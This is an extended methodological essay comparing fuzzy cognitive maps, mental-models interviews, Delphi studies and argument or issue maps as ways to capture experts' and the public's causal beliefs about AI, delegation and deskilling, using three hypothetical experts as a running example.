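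Panda and colleagues had a language model draw a map from a 2023 newspaper essay on ChatGPT by Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher. The map has 15 concepts and settles into a repeating four-step cycle. Wide use of generative AI raises human knowledge and helps leaders govern ethically, but it also brings risks. People then trust an AI they do not understand, and misinformation spreads while education and science improve. In the last step, generative AI is widely used again, but without ethical leadership. Panda and colleagues interpret this as a prediction that generative AI will grow "in waves or cycles". They acknowledge that the essay does not mention such a cycle, but argue that it implies one.

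C's run is a reason to doubt this interpretation. Osoba and Kosko note that maps whose concepts are either on or off usually end in a cycle, so the update rule may contribute as much to the waves as the essay does. Running the same map with a more gradual function would help separate the two effects. Even if the cycle persisted, it would follow from what three authors wrote in one essay, which none of them has had a chance to correct.

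In *ChatGPT's Future in Higher Ed*, Forman, Papashvili and colleagues studied how ChatGPT would affect bachelor's programmes over the following three years. They combined interviews with 12 educators, an analysis of media coverage, and cognitive mapping with Z-numbers, which pair each judgment with an estimate of its reliability. The educators know their classrooms well, but a three-year horizon excludes most of the slow changes that A, B and C disagree about.

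*Potential AI-based Use of Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping in Postgraduate Supervision* (Nyirenda and Chisanga, 2026) describes a study at the Copperbelt University in Zambia. The researchers used GPT-4o to help generate the concepts and consulted 27 staff and students about them. They then asked 36 participants to rate the links from 1 (very weak) to 5 (very strong), and averaged and rescaled the ratings. The map has 23 concepts and 27 links, and student motivation receives the most influence. Despite the title, AI is not one of the concepts. The chapter does not examine differences between participants, so readers cannot tell whether supervisors and students hold different causal models. The rescaling method also matters, because dividing the ratings by five would turn a "very weak" link into 0.2, while stretching the scale to run from 0 to 1 would reduce it to 0, removing the link.

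An earlier proposal concerned progress in AI rather than its social effects. In *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019) looked back at a 2009 workshop where 13 experts tried to agree on a roadmap to human-level AI. The participants tended to favour roadmaps that matched their own research, and the workshop produced only a loose set of milestones. Gruetzemacher and Paradice suggested that fuzzy cognitive maps might be adapted for a new attempt, since the maps can combine experts' subjective knowledge with technological and economic indicators. They still preferred scenario network mapping, in which workshops link about 30 to 50 scenarios into a network.

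### Whether a run simulates society

Osoba and Kosko present fuzzy cognitive maps as a way to simulate policy. The maps are less numerically precise than probabilistic models, but they allow feedback loops and predict patterns. Osoba and Kosko's map of the United States and China translates the political scientist Graham Allison's account of the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war when a rising power challenges a ruling one. The simulation ends in war-like conflict in nearly 80 per cent of input scenarios.

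That figure is a share of scenarios. It would be a probability of conflict only if every scenario were equally likely, as Osoba and Kosko assume in computing it, and Allison's causal claims were true. For it to show what Allison's account implies, the map only has to translate the account faithfully and use a suitable update rule.

Researchers who make fuzzy cognitive maps with communities tend not to present them as exact. *Four analysis moments for fuzzy cognitive mapping in participatory research* describes the maps as soft models of what stakeholders know about causes, and says that each map is partial and changes over time. *Mapping the perceived impacts of a social innovation program on women's agency* cautions that scenario runs are not based on exact measurements of the links.

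This more modest view is easier to defend, but it can still attribute too much to the expert. Expert A endorsed three arrows but never chose a squashing function. In Huang and Vishnoi's equations for the same loop, each term represents a process that A could dispute, such as learning from unaided work. In a fuzzy map, by contrast, the same function usually governs skill, trust and the power of providers, and a step has no fixed length, so one step might be a month for delegation and a decade for skill.

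A run can also be used to forecast what the expert will do. *From Distance Learning to Integrated Digital Learning* cites three uses of such maps: explaining people's decisions, predicting their future ones, and helping them reflect on how they see a situation. For instance, a prediction about whether A will recommend training can be checked against A's next policy paper.

To help C reflect, the analyst can show C the eight-step cycle and ask whether C expects anything like it. C might say yes and explain which delay causes the overshoot. C might instead say that the correction is gentle, which would rule out full-strength links, or that skill is never lost once gained, which would mean the map misrepresented C's beliefs from the start.

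## Comparing the mental models of experts and the public

Most people whose work and skills AI may change are not experts on its effects, but they hold causal beliefs about those effects that influence how they use AI and which policies they support. Researchers who study how to inform the public about hazards have a method for comparing such beliefs with those of experts. In *Our Mental Models Approach*, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) complain that communicators typically ask technical experts what people should be told, and so never find out what their readers already believe. The chapter comes from their book *Risk Communication*, which sets out an alternative that starts from people's mental models, the inner pictures of how something works that they use to reason.

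### From an expert diagram to a tested message

Researchers first review the literature, consult experts, and combine what they learn in an influence diagram, a tool that decision analysts developed to summarise uncertain decisions. In *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (2023), Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff explain that an arrow in the diagram means that knowing one factor should influence predictions of another. For example, knowing someone's age helps predict whether they will have severe COVID-19.

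An arrow on a causal map means that one thing affects another, not just that it helps to predict it. Complaints about an agency's reports help to predict how skilled its inspectors are, so an influence diagram could have an arrow from complaints to skill. On a causal map the arrow would run from skill to complaints, because complaining does not make inspectors less skilled. Influence diagrams also normally contain no loops, so to include A's loop an analyst would have to split the concepts by date, so that delegation this year affects skill next year, which affects delegation the year after.

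The two kinds of diagram also differ in what they cover. A person's causal map contains only what that person believes. Researchers build an influence diagram around a decision that the audience faces, and leave out expert knowledge irrelevant to it. *Creating an Expert Model of the Risk*, another chapter of the book, points out that the resulting diagram need not match what any one expert has in mind.

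The next step is to interview lay people. Interviewers begin with very open questions, because a specific question can teach the interviewee something. *Assessing what to address in science communication* (Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom, 2013) gives an example from a study of smart electricity meters, which utilities were installing to charge more at peak hours. Interviewees who were asked only what they had heard about the meters expected advice on saving electricity and feedback on each appliance. An early question about peak prices would have changed these beliefs before the interviewers could record them. Interviewers therefore raise the topics on the expert diagram only when the interviewee has nothing more to add.

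Ten to 15 interviews are often enough to collect the most common beliefs, but too few to show how common each one is. To measure this, researchers give a questionnaire to a larger sample. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom prefer true-or-false statements to multiple-choice questions, which are more likely to give away the answer. With either format, people who repeatedly read a false statement may later remember it as true.

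Finally, the researchers write and test a message that addresses the gaps and errors they have found. Members of the audience think aloud as they read a draft, which reveals passages they misunderstand. A randomised trial can then compare people who received the message with people who did not. *Evaluating Risk Communications* (Bostrom et al., 1994) also includes problem-solving tests, which can show whether readers can reason with what they have learned or only repeat it.

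### Coding an interview

Before they write the questionnaire, at least two coders independently compare each interview with the expert diagram. They look for four kinds of belief:

- **Shared** beliefs appear in both the interview and the diagram.
- **Missing** beliefs appear only in the diagram. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom found that people interviewed about childhood vaccination described how it protects the vaccinated person, but left out how it protects the community.
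- **Wrong** beliefs contradict the diagram. In a study of radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in homes, people assumed that the contamination was long-lasting, although householders can readily fix it.
- **Lay-only** beliefs appear only in the interview. Experts in Kenya did not know that consumers avoided disinfected poultry because they feared the disinfectant.

Suppose A's map is the expert diagram, and the interviewee is a building inspector whose agency uses AI to draft reports. The inspector makes three claims. The first is that younger colleagues can no longer write a report unaided, now that the software does it for them. The second is that anyone who reads carefully can spot the software's mistakes, even someone who could not have written the report. The third is that since drafting became faster, managers have scheduled more site visits, which leaves less time for checking.

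The first claim matches A's negative link from delegation to skill, so the coders mark it as shared. The second contradicts A's link from skill to the ability to check, so they mark it as wrong. The third is lay-only and adds the concept of workload, which rises with delegation and lowers the ability to check. The inspector never says that less skilled people delegate more, so that link is missing. Without it there is no loop, so the inspector, unlike A, has no reason to expect a loss of skill to lead to more delegation and further loss of skill.

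A message based on this comparison might warn inspectors that people who stop writing reports get worse at checking them, and advise inspectors to write some reports unaided. An inspector reading the draft aloud might ask when they are supposed to do this, given all the extra visits. The advice needs to account for workload, which A's map omits. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff expect such gaps. They recommend adding factors from the interviews to the expert diagram and, if necessary, bringing in scientists who know about those factors.

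### Comparisons of experts and the public on AI

Studies that compare what experts and the public think about AI have used only parts of this procedure, if any. For *Reflection of Its Creators*, Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 members of the public and 20 AI experts in the United States. They asked both groups almost the same questions and did not code the public's answers against an expert diagram. Both groups described AI by comparing it with what makes humans distinctive and raised ethical concerns about how people make and use it. Their views were similar, though expressed slightly differently.

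The choice of participants may explain some of this similarity. Twenty of the 25 members of the public had at least a bachelor's degree, and only 13 of the 20 experts rated their own knowledge of AI as high or expert. The interview guide used by Jensen and colleagues also has only one direct question about causes, which is what would lead the interviewee to trust AI more or less. Others include whether people trust AI, what it will be able to do, and whether its impact will be positive or negative.

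Ho and Goh (2025), in *Explicating multiple dimensions of public's and technology developers' mental models*, held seven focus groups about autonomous vehicles with drivers, non-drivers and technology developers in Singapore. All three groups saw benefits in new transport services using the vehicles. They differed notably over the risks of the technology itself and the risks to society. These categories sort beliefs by topic, so a difference over risks to society could mean that the groups fear different harms, or that they expect the same harm for different reasons.

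Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom advise against using focus groups to study what individuals understand, because participants tend to hold back beliefs that the others don't share. A developer with private doubts about safety might say nothing, and a researcher coding the transcript would then treat those doubts as missing. Focus groups may therefore make each group look more united than it is.

The largest of the three studies, *Charting the AI perception gap* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, mainly from Germany and the Netherlands. An earlier version, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), describes the design. The researchers wrote 71 short scenarios, such as "AI creates many jobs", and asked each participant to rate a random 15 on how likely, risky and beneficial they were,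 and how positive or negative overall. On average, the experts considered the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did.

Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, describes this work as mapping mental models. But the survey measured how participants evaluated scenarios, and the ratings don't show what participants think would cause a scenario or follow from it. As with A and B's identical forecasts, people with different causal beliefs can give the same rating. For example, one person may doubt that AI will create many jobs because they expect it to replace workers, and another because they expect it to change very little.

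Brauner and colleagues also estimated how people weigh risks against benefits. Among the experts, perceived benefits influenced the overall rating about three times as strongly as perceived risks, while the public gave risks more weight. These weights describe how people judge an outcome, not how they think it comes about. In both groups, scenarios rated high for benefit tended to be rated low for risk. People could produce this pattern by rating any scenario they like as beneficial and low-risk, without having a mechanism in mind.

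The survey is still useful for deciding what to ask in interviews. For example, experts and the public disagreed about AI deciding legal cases, so an interviewer could ask both groups how they think it would affect judges, defendants and the law. Brauner and colleagues recommend interviews to find out why people group certain threats together. New interviews would also update the evidence, because the survey dates from early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release.

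### Whether experts should set the standard

*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021) describes the aim of the mental models approach as bringing the audience's understanding closer to that of experts. This makes sense for radon, because specialists can measure the gas in a house before and after repairs. A householder who thinks nothing can be done is wrong, and this belief could damage their health. Some beliefs about AI are similar, such as whether a particular program stores what its users type. The effect of delegation on skill is different, because A and C disagree about it and neither has decisive evidence.

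An influence diagram can hide this kind of disagreement, because its arrows show only that one factor helps to predict another and do not need plus or minus signs. Without the signs, the maps of A and C are identical, so both experts could approve the same diagram even though A expects delegation to lower skill and C expects it to raise skill. *How Dutch orthopedic healthcare professionals perceive antibiotic resistance* (Vonken, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2025) reports that all three of its experts considered the diagram a good representation. This is reassuring for antibiotic resistance, where few people dispute that overuse makes the problem worse, but similar approval would be less reassuring for AI and skill, where the experts disagree about the sign.

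The standard also depends on whom researchers consult. Researchers studying contaminants in Dutch drinking water held workshops with water companies, industry and the authorities, and used the participants' views as an indication of what consumers need to know (*How to Address Consumers' Concerns and Information Needs*, 2021). If AI providers helped draw a diagram of delegation, they might leave out B's links to and from provider power. Coders would then mark a citizen's worry about provider power as lay-only, even though B shares it.

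Defining the problem involves similar choices. According to a National Academies text on risk, experts who assess chlorine compounds must decide whether to consider a narrow class, such as dioxins, or thousands of compounds together, and this choice affects the result. Similarly, a diagram that defines deskilling as what current inspectors forget would leave out the skills of trainees whom agencies never hire.

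Lay people may also know things that experts do not, especially about their own work. Six of the 12 professionals who answered Vonken and colleagues' open-ended questionnaire considered themselves experts on antibiotic resistance. An inspector who has watched colleagues lose the ability to write reports has evidence C may not have. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center presented surveys in which many Americans shared the inspector's concern, fearing that AI would degrade core human abilities.

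First-hand experience has limits, however. The inspector can see that younger colleagues write worse reports, but may not be able to tell whether the cause is the software or a cut to the agency's training budget in the same year. People can also fail to notice their own skills fading while the software keeps producing good reports. The inspector is probably a better authority on the extra site visits than on the cause of the decline in skill.

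Researchers can compare the groups without treating either as the standard. *Differences in perceived sources of uncertainty in natural hazards science advice* (2024) compared maps of where uncertainty comes from, each made by one of 31 people in New Zealand, who ranged from scientists to members of the public with no advanced scientific training. People with more scientific training tended to make more organised maps. Scientists focused on formal models of risk, while lay people focused more on control and safety. Without a standard, this design cannot identify mistakes, and a well-organised map may still be inaccurate.

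A better solution for disputed questions is to use several expert diagrams as rival standards. Coders can break the interview into links once and then compare them with each expert's causal map, which adds little to the work of interviewing and coding. The inspector's interview would produce these results:

| Inspector's belief | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation lowers skill | Shared | Shared | Wrong |
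| Checking does not depend on skill | Wrong | Lay-only | Wrong |
| Delegation adds site visits, which leave less time to check | Lay-only | Lay-only | Lay-only |
| Links the inspector does not mention | Skill → delegation | Delegation → provider power; provider power → delegation | Skill → delegation |

"Wrong" now means only that the inspector contradicts a particular expert. The claim that checking does not depend on skill contradicts both A and C, so there is more reason to correct it than the claim that delegation lowers skill. Researchers could test it by planting errors in reports and seeing whether people who can write such reports find more of them than people who cannot. None of the three experts mentions workload, so the researchers should ask all of them whether they accept the inspector's account.

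Rival standards also change the questionnaire and the message. The researchers cannot use true-or-false statements about the effect of delegation on skill, because they do not have a correct answer. They can instead ask respondents how far they agree with A's view and with C's. In the message, they can tell inspectors that experts disagree and why.

The researchers still have to decide which experts' maps to include. If they accept a map from anyone with relevant credentials, they may find an expert to support almost any lay belief, and hardly any will count as mistakes. They could require each expert to give evidence for the disputed links, and leave out any link for which the expert has no evidence.

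## Delphi studies that collect arguments

An analyst who wants evidence for a disputed link has to ask the experts for it, and should let those who reject the link reply. A Delphi study can do both without bringing the experts together. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, a facilitator sends them a summary of the group's answers, and they answer again, usually for two or three rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to contradict an eminent colleague or change their minds, and communicating through the facilitator's summaries prevents anyone from dominating the discussion. The organisers of a classical Delphi study hope the answers will converge, and they report the consensus as their result.

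*The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) warns that seeking consensus can push answers towards averages and obscure the conditional reasoning behind them. Suppose experts A and B give an event a 70 per cent probability and expert C gives it 20 per cent. If C sees only the median of 70 per cent, C might move to 50 per cent merely because the others are in the majority. The facilitator would then record more agreement even though the experts had not shared any reasons.

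### Two methods that look for dissent

In 1970 Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi, which uses the rounds to find the strongest opposing positions on a policy and the assumptions behind them. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) explain in *Governing rapid technological change* that the method suits questions without a single correct answer. The panel should therefore be mixed, and the facilitator has succeeded if they find two stable, well-argued camps.

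The Finnish futures researcher Osmo Kuusi built on Turoff's method in the 1990s. In his argument Delphi, experts argue for and against statements about the future, and challenge and rate one another's arguments. *University futures* (Virmajoki, Ahlqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a learning process in which the topics that most divide the experts are the most interesting. Panellists may change their minds, but the facilitator does not try to make them agree.

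### An argument Delphi step by step

Suppose a facilitator wants to test the statement "By 2035 most professionals will be unable to do their job without AI". To choose the panel, the facilitator draws up a matrix with kinds of knowledge as rows and interests as columns, then looks for someone to fill each important cell. The rows might be research on learning, the economics of AI markets and daily practice in a profession, and the columns might be employers, employees, AI providers and regulators. A panel made up only of researchers on learning could include A and C, who would argue at length about skill, but might have nobody to raise B's point about providers.

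Panellists have to disagree about the statement. A, B and C would all accept that AI will affect professional skills, so asking them about that would reveal little. The statement about 2035 is better because A and B think it likely and C does not. However, the word "unable" is ambiguous. An inspector who still knows how to write a report may be unable to file one without AI if the agency accepts reports only through a provider's software. The facilitator can see from the first-round arguments how panellists understood the word, and split the statement in two for the second round.

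Panellists then rate the statement and give their reasons anonymously:

| Argument | Position | Causal links |
|---|---|---|
| A: People forget how to do what they hand to AI, and then hand over more. | For | delegation → skill (−); skill → delegation (−) |
| B: Powerful providers get AI written into contracts and software, and each new contract makes them more powerful. | For | provider power → delegation (+); delegation → provider power (+) |
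| C: People who see AI do good work learn from it, and then need less help. | Against | delegation → skill (+); skill → delegation (−) |

Each argument contains two causal links, and a panellist who rejects the argument may be rejecting only one of them, so it helps to split the arguments into single claims before anyone rates them. For example, A and C both use the claim that lower skill increases delegation. A uses it to support the statement, with skill falling, and C uses it to oppose the statement, with skill rising. A list of arguments for and against would put this shared claim on both sides.

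In the next round, the facilitator sends the claims back without names. Panellists can reply to them and rate each one for validity (whether it is true) and relevance (how much it would matter to the statement if it were true). C would give a high relevance rating but a low validity rating to the claim that people forget what they delegate.

These ratings also help explain missing arrows. A's map has no arrow to or from provider power, which could mean that A rejects B's claim or that A never thought of it. If A now rates the claim low for validity, A rejects it. If A rates it high for validity but low for relevance, A thinks the effect is real but too weak to matter. If A rates it high on both, A probably overlooked it and should add it to the map.

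After the last round, the facilitator reports the claims the panel still disagrees about, along with each side's best reasons. Here the main disagreement would be about whether delegating work to AI lowers people's skill, which researchers could test next.

### Two Finnish panels

Pihlainen, Kivinen and Lammintakanen (2016), in *Argumentoiva Delfoi-menetelmä tulevaisuuden johtamisosaamisen tutkimusmenetelmänä*, used an argument Delphi to study the skills that managers in Finnish health care will need. They recruited 33 people, including managers, researchers, politicians and representatives of professional associations. They also invited students, as future health care workers or managers. Panellists placed themselves in a matrix of expertise and interest. Over three rounds in early 2015, the researchers cut the statements from nine to seven and then six, keeping and rewriting those that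 had provoked disagreement.

One statement about hospital managers changed between the first and third rounds. The first version was that managers in 2030 would be health professionals of various kinds with the same management training. Of those who answered, 54 per cent found this very or fairly desirable and 42 per cent very or fairly probable. One panellist hoped that people from outside health care would manage hospitals too. Another replied that a hospital run on experience from a canning factory would be in trouble. By the third round, the statement was that managers' competence would be based on knowledge of both management and health care, and 88 per cent found that desirable.

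The panel seems to have converged on a changed statement, and hardly anyone would object to managers who understand both management and health care. In their comments, panellists still disagreed about whether senior managers should be doctors, other health professionals or professional managers. They also gave causal mechanisms. One wrote that staff never come to trust a manager trained entirely outside the field, and another that people who rise through the ranks absorb the culture on the way.

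Pihlainen and colleagues acknowledge that panellists disagreed more in their comments than in their ratings. They suggest that panellists may have expressed themselves more mildly on a scale than in words, or that the statements did not distinguish well enough between their views. The wording of the last statement makes the second explanation plausible.

Virmajoki and colleagues built disagreement into their questionnaire by using 22 pairs of opposing statements about universities in 2040. One pair contrasted a university devoted to commercial partnerships with one devoted to educating engaged citizens. There was no statement in between, so participants could not choose a compromise. In early 2024, 54 staff and students of the University of Turku rated how probable and desirable each future was and explained why.

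Participants rated interdisciplinary universities high on both scales and specialised ones in the middle. Many argued that collaboration between disciplines works only if the disciplines themselves are strong, so the ratings alone could be misread as a wish to move from specialised universities to interdisciplinary ones. The researchers had written the two futures as opposites, but these participants saw specialisation as a cause of interdisciplinary success. The statements about global and local universities received mixed ratings, partly because people meant different things by "global" and "local", so much of that spread may not have been disagreement.

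The study collected arguments more successfully than it tested them. Participants could read and answer one another's comments in the second round, but very few revised anything, and those who did mostly strengthened their own arguments. The research team had chosen participants by role and unit but could not report each group's answers, because readers might have identified individuals. Readers therefore cannot tell whether administrators and researchers held different causal beliefs.

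### Delphi studies of AI

No published argument Delphi appears to have asked experts how AI will change human skill or the distribution of power over decades. The closest is a policy Delphi on European AI governance by Ojanen and colleagues, who in 2024 put two rounds of questions to 29 people from policymaking, academia, think tanks and, in a few cases, industry. Several respondents stressed the importance of citizen participation in their comments, although it came last when they ranked priorities for governance. A reader of the ranking alone would conclude that the panel cared little about participation. One respondent considered it even more important to define the governance mechanisms that participation would feed into. This is a causal condition, because it means participation has little effect unless an institution acts on it.

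Some respondents also feared that depending on generative AI could weaken people's cognitive abilities, which resembles A's link from delegation to skill. Nobody with C's view had a proper chance to answer them, because the researchers passed on only general findings from the first round. They did this because the first round had produced so much text and new experts were joining for the second.

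A Delphi study of AI and disability by the American Foundation for the Blind lists the statements on which its panel did not reach consensus. One was that AI increases the stigma of disability, for example because artificial vision creates pressure for all bodies to conform. The organisers note that panellists may have disagreed because they interpreted a statement differently, expected different futures or rejected one of the statement's premises. A facilitator cannot tell from the ratings which of these happened, and so cannot tell whether to reword the statement, ask about the forecast or ask about the premise.

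### What 272 experts rated

The largest recent Delphi on AI had a different purpose, which was to compare risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), led from the MIT FutureTech research group, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. In three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses of over $100 billion within five years. The experts did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that companies and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

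The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10 per cent under business as usual. With pragmatic measures, five stayed above that level. The probability fell from 18 to 11 per cent for the concentration of power, and from about 22 to 12 per cent for dangerous AI capabilities. The panel considered AI users and the wider public most vulnerable, and assigned most responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. These results are useful for deciding which risks to address first and who should address them.

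The numbers provide much less information about mechanisms. Saeri and colleagues point out that experts may have imagined different causal pathways to the same level of harm, and different policies as pragmatic measures. The fall from 18 to 11 per cent therefore does not show which policy would work, or which causal link it would weaken. A and B could both have given these numbers even if A was thinking of training and B of competition law.

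The list of risks also limits which causal links experts could dispute or rate. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" covers people who delegate key decisions to AI and may become "cognitively enfeebled", so its definition already contains A's link from delegation to skill. C could express disagreement with that link only by expecting little harm. Concentration of power is a separate risk, so experts had nowhere to rate B's link from delegation to provider power. Experts rated only the fields they knew, so the figures for the two risks come from partly different people.

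Some experts did connect them in their written comments. One imagined people delegating more and more decisions to tools owned by two companies, which would weaken critical thinking and make the owners more influential. That comment combines A's link from delegation to skill with B's link from delegation to provider power, but omits B's link from provider power back to delegation. Another expert called overreliance "self-reinforcing" without saying what reinforces it, so the loop could be A's or B's. In an argument Delphi, the facilitator would have asked that expert what reinforces it, and the other panellists would have rated the answer.

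This design also puts slow change at a disadvantage, because the period ends in 2030 and, as Saeri and colleagues concede, experts may find it easier to imagine the severity thresholds for security threats than for gradual social shifts. Overreliance came 20th out of 24 for severity but eighth when all the experts chose their three main concerns. Some may have had a worry that the severity scale did not capture. The researchers conclude that a Delphi "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements, and suggest adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together openly.

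### Editing, persuasion and dropout

Collecting arguments gives the facilitator considerable power over how panellists' views are presented. A facilitator who shortens A's argument to "AI causes deskilling" removes the claim that lost skill leads to more delegation, and so removes the feedback loop. Pihlainen and colleagues tried to avoid this by quoting dissenting comments word for word in the next round and giving panellists the full record of each round, but they still chose which comments to quote and how to rewrite the statements.

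When a panel has hundreds of members, nobody will read every comment. Saeri and colleagues placed an AI-written summary above the original comments so that panellists could check the summary against them. At least one expert relied on the summary, defending a rating by agreeing with a "summary comment". Virmajoki and colleagues mention another remedy, a real-time version of the argument Delphi with no editor, in which panellists see all the arguments as they arrive and software continually ranks them. If the ranking depends on votes, however, early arguments have more time to collect them, and a good argument that arrives late may go unread.

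A persuasive argument can also be false. Anonymity hides the author's status, but panellists can still be swayed by good writing, and Pihlainen and colleagues caution that the best experts do not always produce the best arguments. One of the MIT panellists raised their estimate of the harm from competition between AI developers after reading the others' comments. They may have learned something, or they may have been swayed by a vivid story. Asking panellists to rate validity separately helps a little, because they then consider whether a claim is true as well as whether it matters. But a high rating shows only that the panel believes the claim. The facilitator can also ask for evidence with each argument and separately report the ratings of panellists who know the subject.

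Dropout is a particular danger when the aim is to preserve disagreement. If C grows tired of being in the minority and leaves after the first round, the rest of the panel will seem to agree that delegation lowers skill. Pihlainen and colleagues telephoned people before the study, kept the gaps between rounds to a week and sent reminders. Participation fell only from 31 to 27 and then 25. Saeri and colleagues pre-filled the form with each expert's earlier answers to save time, and 79 per cent completed all three rounds.

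Ojanen and colleagues had more difficulty keeping respondents. Only 12 of the 22 people who answered the first round returned, and the team added seven new people to widen the range of views. They found no systematic difference between the ratings of returning and new respondents, but the ten who left may still have thought differently. Comparing their first-round answers with those of the people who stayed would help to check this. The facilitator can also keep showing the panel the arguments of people who leave, so that panelists still see C's case if C drops out.

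## Maps of arguments and issues in AI debates

A Delphi panel produces a long list of claims, replies and ratings. A diagram can show which replies address which claims, and several groups have drawn such diagrams of the debate about AI's dangers. Many of the arrows in these diagrams do not represent causal links, although the diagrams look like causal maps.

### Causes and reasons

The word "because" can introduce a cause or a reason to believe something. Suppose B makes two remarks about building inspectors:

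1. Young inspectors cannot write a report unaided, because agencies have handed the writing to AI.
2. Agencies must be delegating more than they admit, because so many young inspectors cannot write a report unaided.

Remark 1 names a cause. In remark 2, B cites the inspectors' lack of skill as evidence that agencies delegate a lot, not as a cause of the delegation. Both remarks rest on the same causal link, from delegation to skill. But a coder who reads the "because" in remark 2 as causal will add a negative link from skill to delegation, and the two links form A's reinforcing loop. Readers of this map would conclude that B expects training to reduce delegation, when B thinks training would achieve very little.

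If the coder can still reach B, they can settle the matter by asking whether agencies would delegate less if their inspectors were better trained. With a document, the coder can try replacing "because" with "and I know this because", which preserves the meaning of remark 2 but not of remark 1. *The Causal News Corpus* (2022), which labelled sentences from news reports as causal or non-causal, followed a similar rule and did not count a "because" as causal if it only justifies a belief.

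A reason can be a cause or an effect of what it supports. *Classifying Argumentative Relations Using Logical Mechanisms and Argumentation Schemes* (2021) gives the example of Walmart's record revenue, which supports the claim that its share price will rise, since revenue affects the price. A gallery's loss of half its paintings in a month supports the claim that it will soon close, but here the planned closure explains the loss. An arrow that means only "supports" would not distinguish the two cases.

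One remedy is to draw the two relations differently. In *Representing causal knowledge in sense-making software for crime analysis*, van den Braak, van Oostendorp and colleagues tested a program in which arrows within a story run from events to what they explain, and arrows from testimony run to what it indicates. Potential users preferred this arrangement and made fewer errors interpreting the diagrams.

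### Arguments, questions and positions

An argument map shows claims, with arrows for support and attack. For example, someone might argue that inspectors should write every tenth report unaided, from two premises: inspectors lose skills they do not practise, and inspectors who cannot write a report cannot check one. The argument needs both premises, so many maps join them under a single arrow. A critic can attack either premise, or accept both and attack the step to the conclusion, for instance by pointing out that unaided reports would take too long.

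Some argument maps put plus and minus signs on their arrows, as in *Epistemic Graphs for Representing and Reasoning with Positive and Negative Influences* (2018). A plus sign means that someone who accepts one argument has more reason to accept another. B's remark 2 would justify a plus arrow of this kind, although B's causal map has no arrow from skill to anything else.

Argument maps start from a claim, but policy discussions often start from a question with several possible answers. In *Issues as Elements of Information Systems*, Kunz and Rittel (1970) proposed a notation for these discussions, the issue-based information system (IBIS). It records issues (usually written as questions), positions that answer them, and arguments for or against the positions. They intended it for political planning, and according to the abstract (CogNexus Institute, *Dedicated to Building Shared Understanding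 of Wicked Problems*), government agencies were already trying three versions operated by hand.

Rittel believed that design problems have no objective criteria for settling disagreements. *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (Fischer, Lemke and colleagues, 1991) explains that he considered closing a question a matter of judgment and politics, so the network keeps the rejected answers along with the selected ones. *Issue-Based Information Systems for Design* (Noble and Rittel, 1988) adds that arguments can support or object to other arguments, and that new issues that arise along the way are handled the same way. Observers can later trace how a group reached its decision.

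Jeff Conklin, who founded the CogNexus Institute, developed dialogue mapping, a way to use the notation during meetings. A facilitator draws the map on a screen that everyone can see. After each remark, the facilitator decides whether it is a question, a position or an argument, writes a short version, attaches it to the map and checks the wording with the speaker. If someone repeats a point, the facilitator can show them where it already appears on the map. If a remark changes the subject, the facilitator records it as a new question so that it does not interrupt discussion of the old one.

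Suppose A and C discuss the rule about every tenth report. A supports it because people forget what they do not practise. C opposes it because inspectors learn from reading the AI's drafts. A replies that busy inspectors barely read the drafts. The facilitator notices that both are now arguing about what happens to skill, and adds a question:

| No. | Element | Content | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
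| 1 | Question | Should inspectors write every tenth report unaided? | |
| 2 | Position (A) | Yes | 1 |
| 3 | Argument for (A) | Inspectors forget what they do not practise | 2 |
| 4 | Position (C) | No | 1 |
| 5 | Argument for (C) | Inspectors learn from the AI's drafts | 4 |
| 6 | Argument against (A) | Busy inspectors barely read the drafts | 5 |
| 7 | Question | Does using AI make inspectors better or worse at writing alone? | 3 and 5 |
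| 8 | Position (A) | Worse | 7 |
| 9 | Position (C) | Better | 7 |

Question 7 is about the disputed sign of the link from delegation to skill. A and C began by disagreeing about a rule, and now have a question they could answer with a trial. Even if the results supported A, C might still oppose the rule because it would take too much time. The facilitator would add that as another argument under position 4.

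Feedback is harder to record. If A now says that inspectors who lose skill hand over even more work, the facilitator will probably enter this as another argument for position 2. A's two causal links then appear as separate arguments, and the map doesn't show that they form a loop. The facilitator can't simply join them with arrows of support, because those arrows stand for reasons rather than causes. Read as reasons, "skill will fall because delegation will rise, and delegation will rise because skill will fall" is a circular argument. The facilitator can instead write the whole loop as one claim, "delegation and loss of skill reinforce each other", and collect separate evidence for each half.

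### Modeling Transformative AI Risks

In 2019, AI safety researchers Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah diagrammed the main disagreements about AI safety. A team led by Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander expanded the diagram into a much larger map in 2021 and 2022. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes this map, which covers routes to high-level machine intelligence (roughly, AI that can do almost all the intellectual work people do), how quickly such AI might improve, which safety research might help, and how people might lose control of AI.

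Each point on this map is a hypothesis or an uncertain quantity, and the arrows, like those of an influence diagram, show which points help to predict others. The team stated that the map is not a causal model, although some of its arrows represent causes. Specialists disagree about what such arrows mean. *BARD* (2020), which describes how groups can build probabilistic networks using a Delphi process, treats the arrows of a Bayesian network as probabilistic dependencies that are causal only in some networks, while *Epistemic Graphs* defines them all as causal influences.

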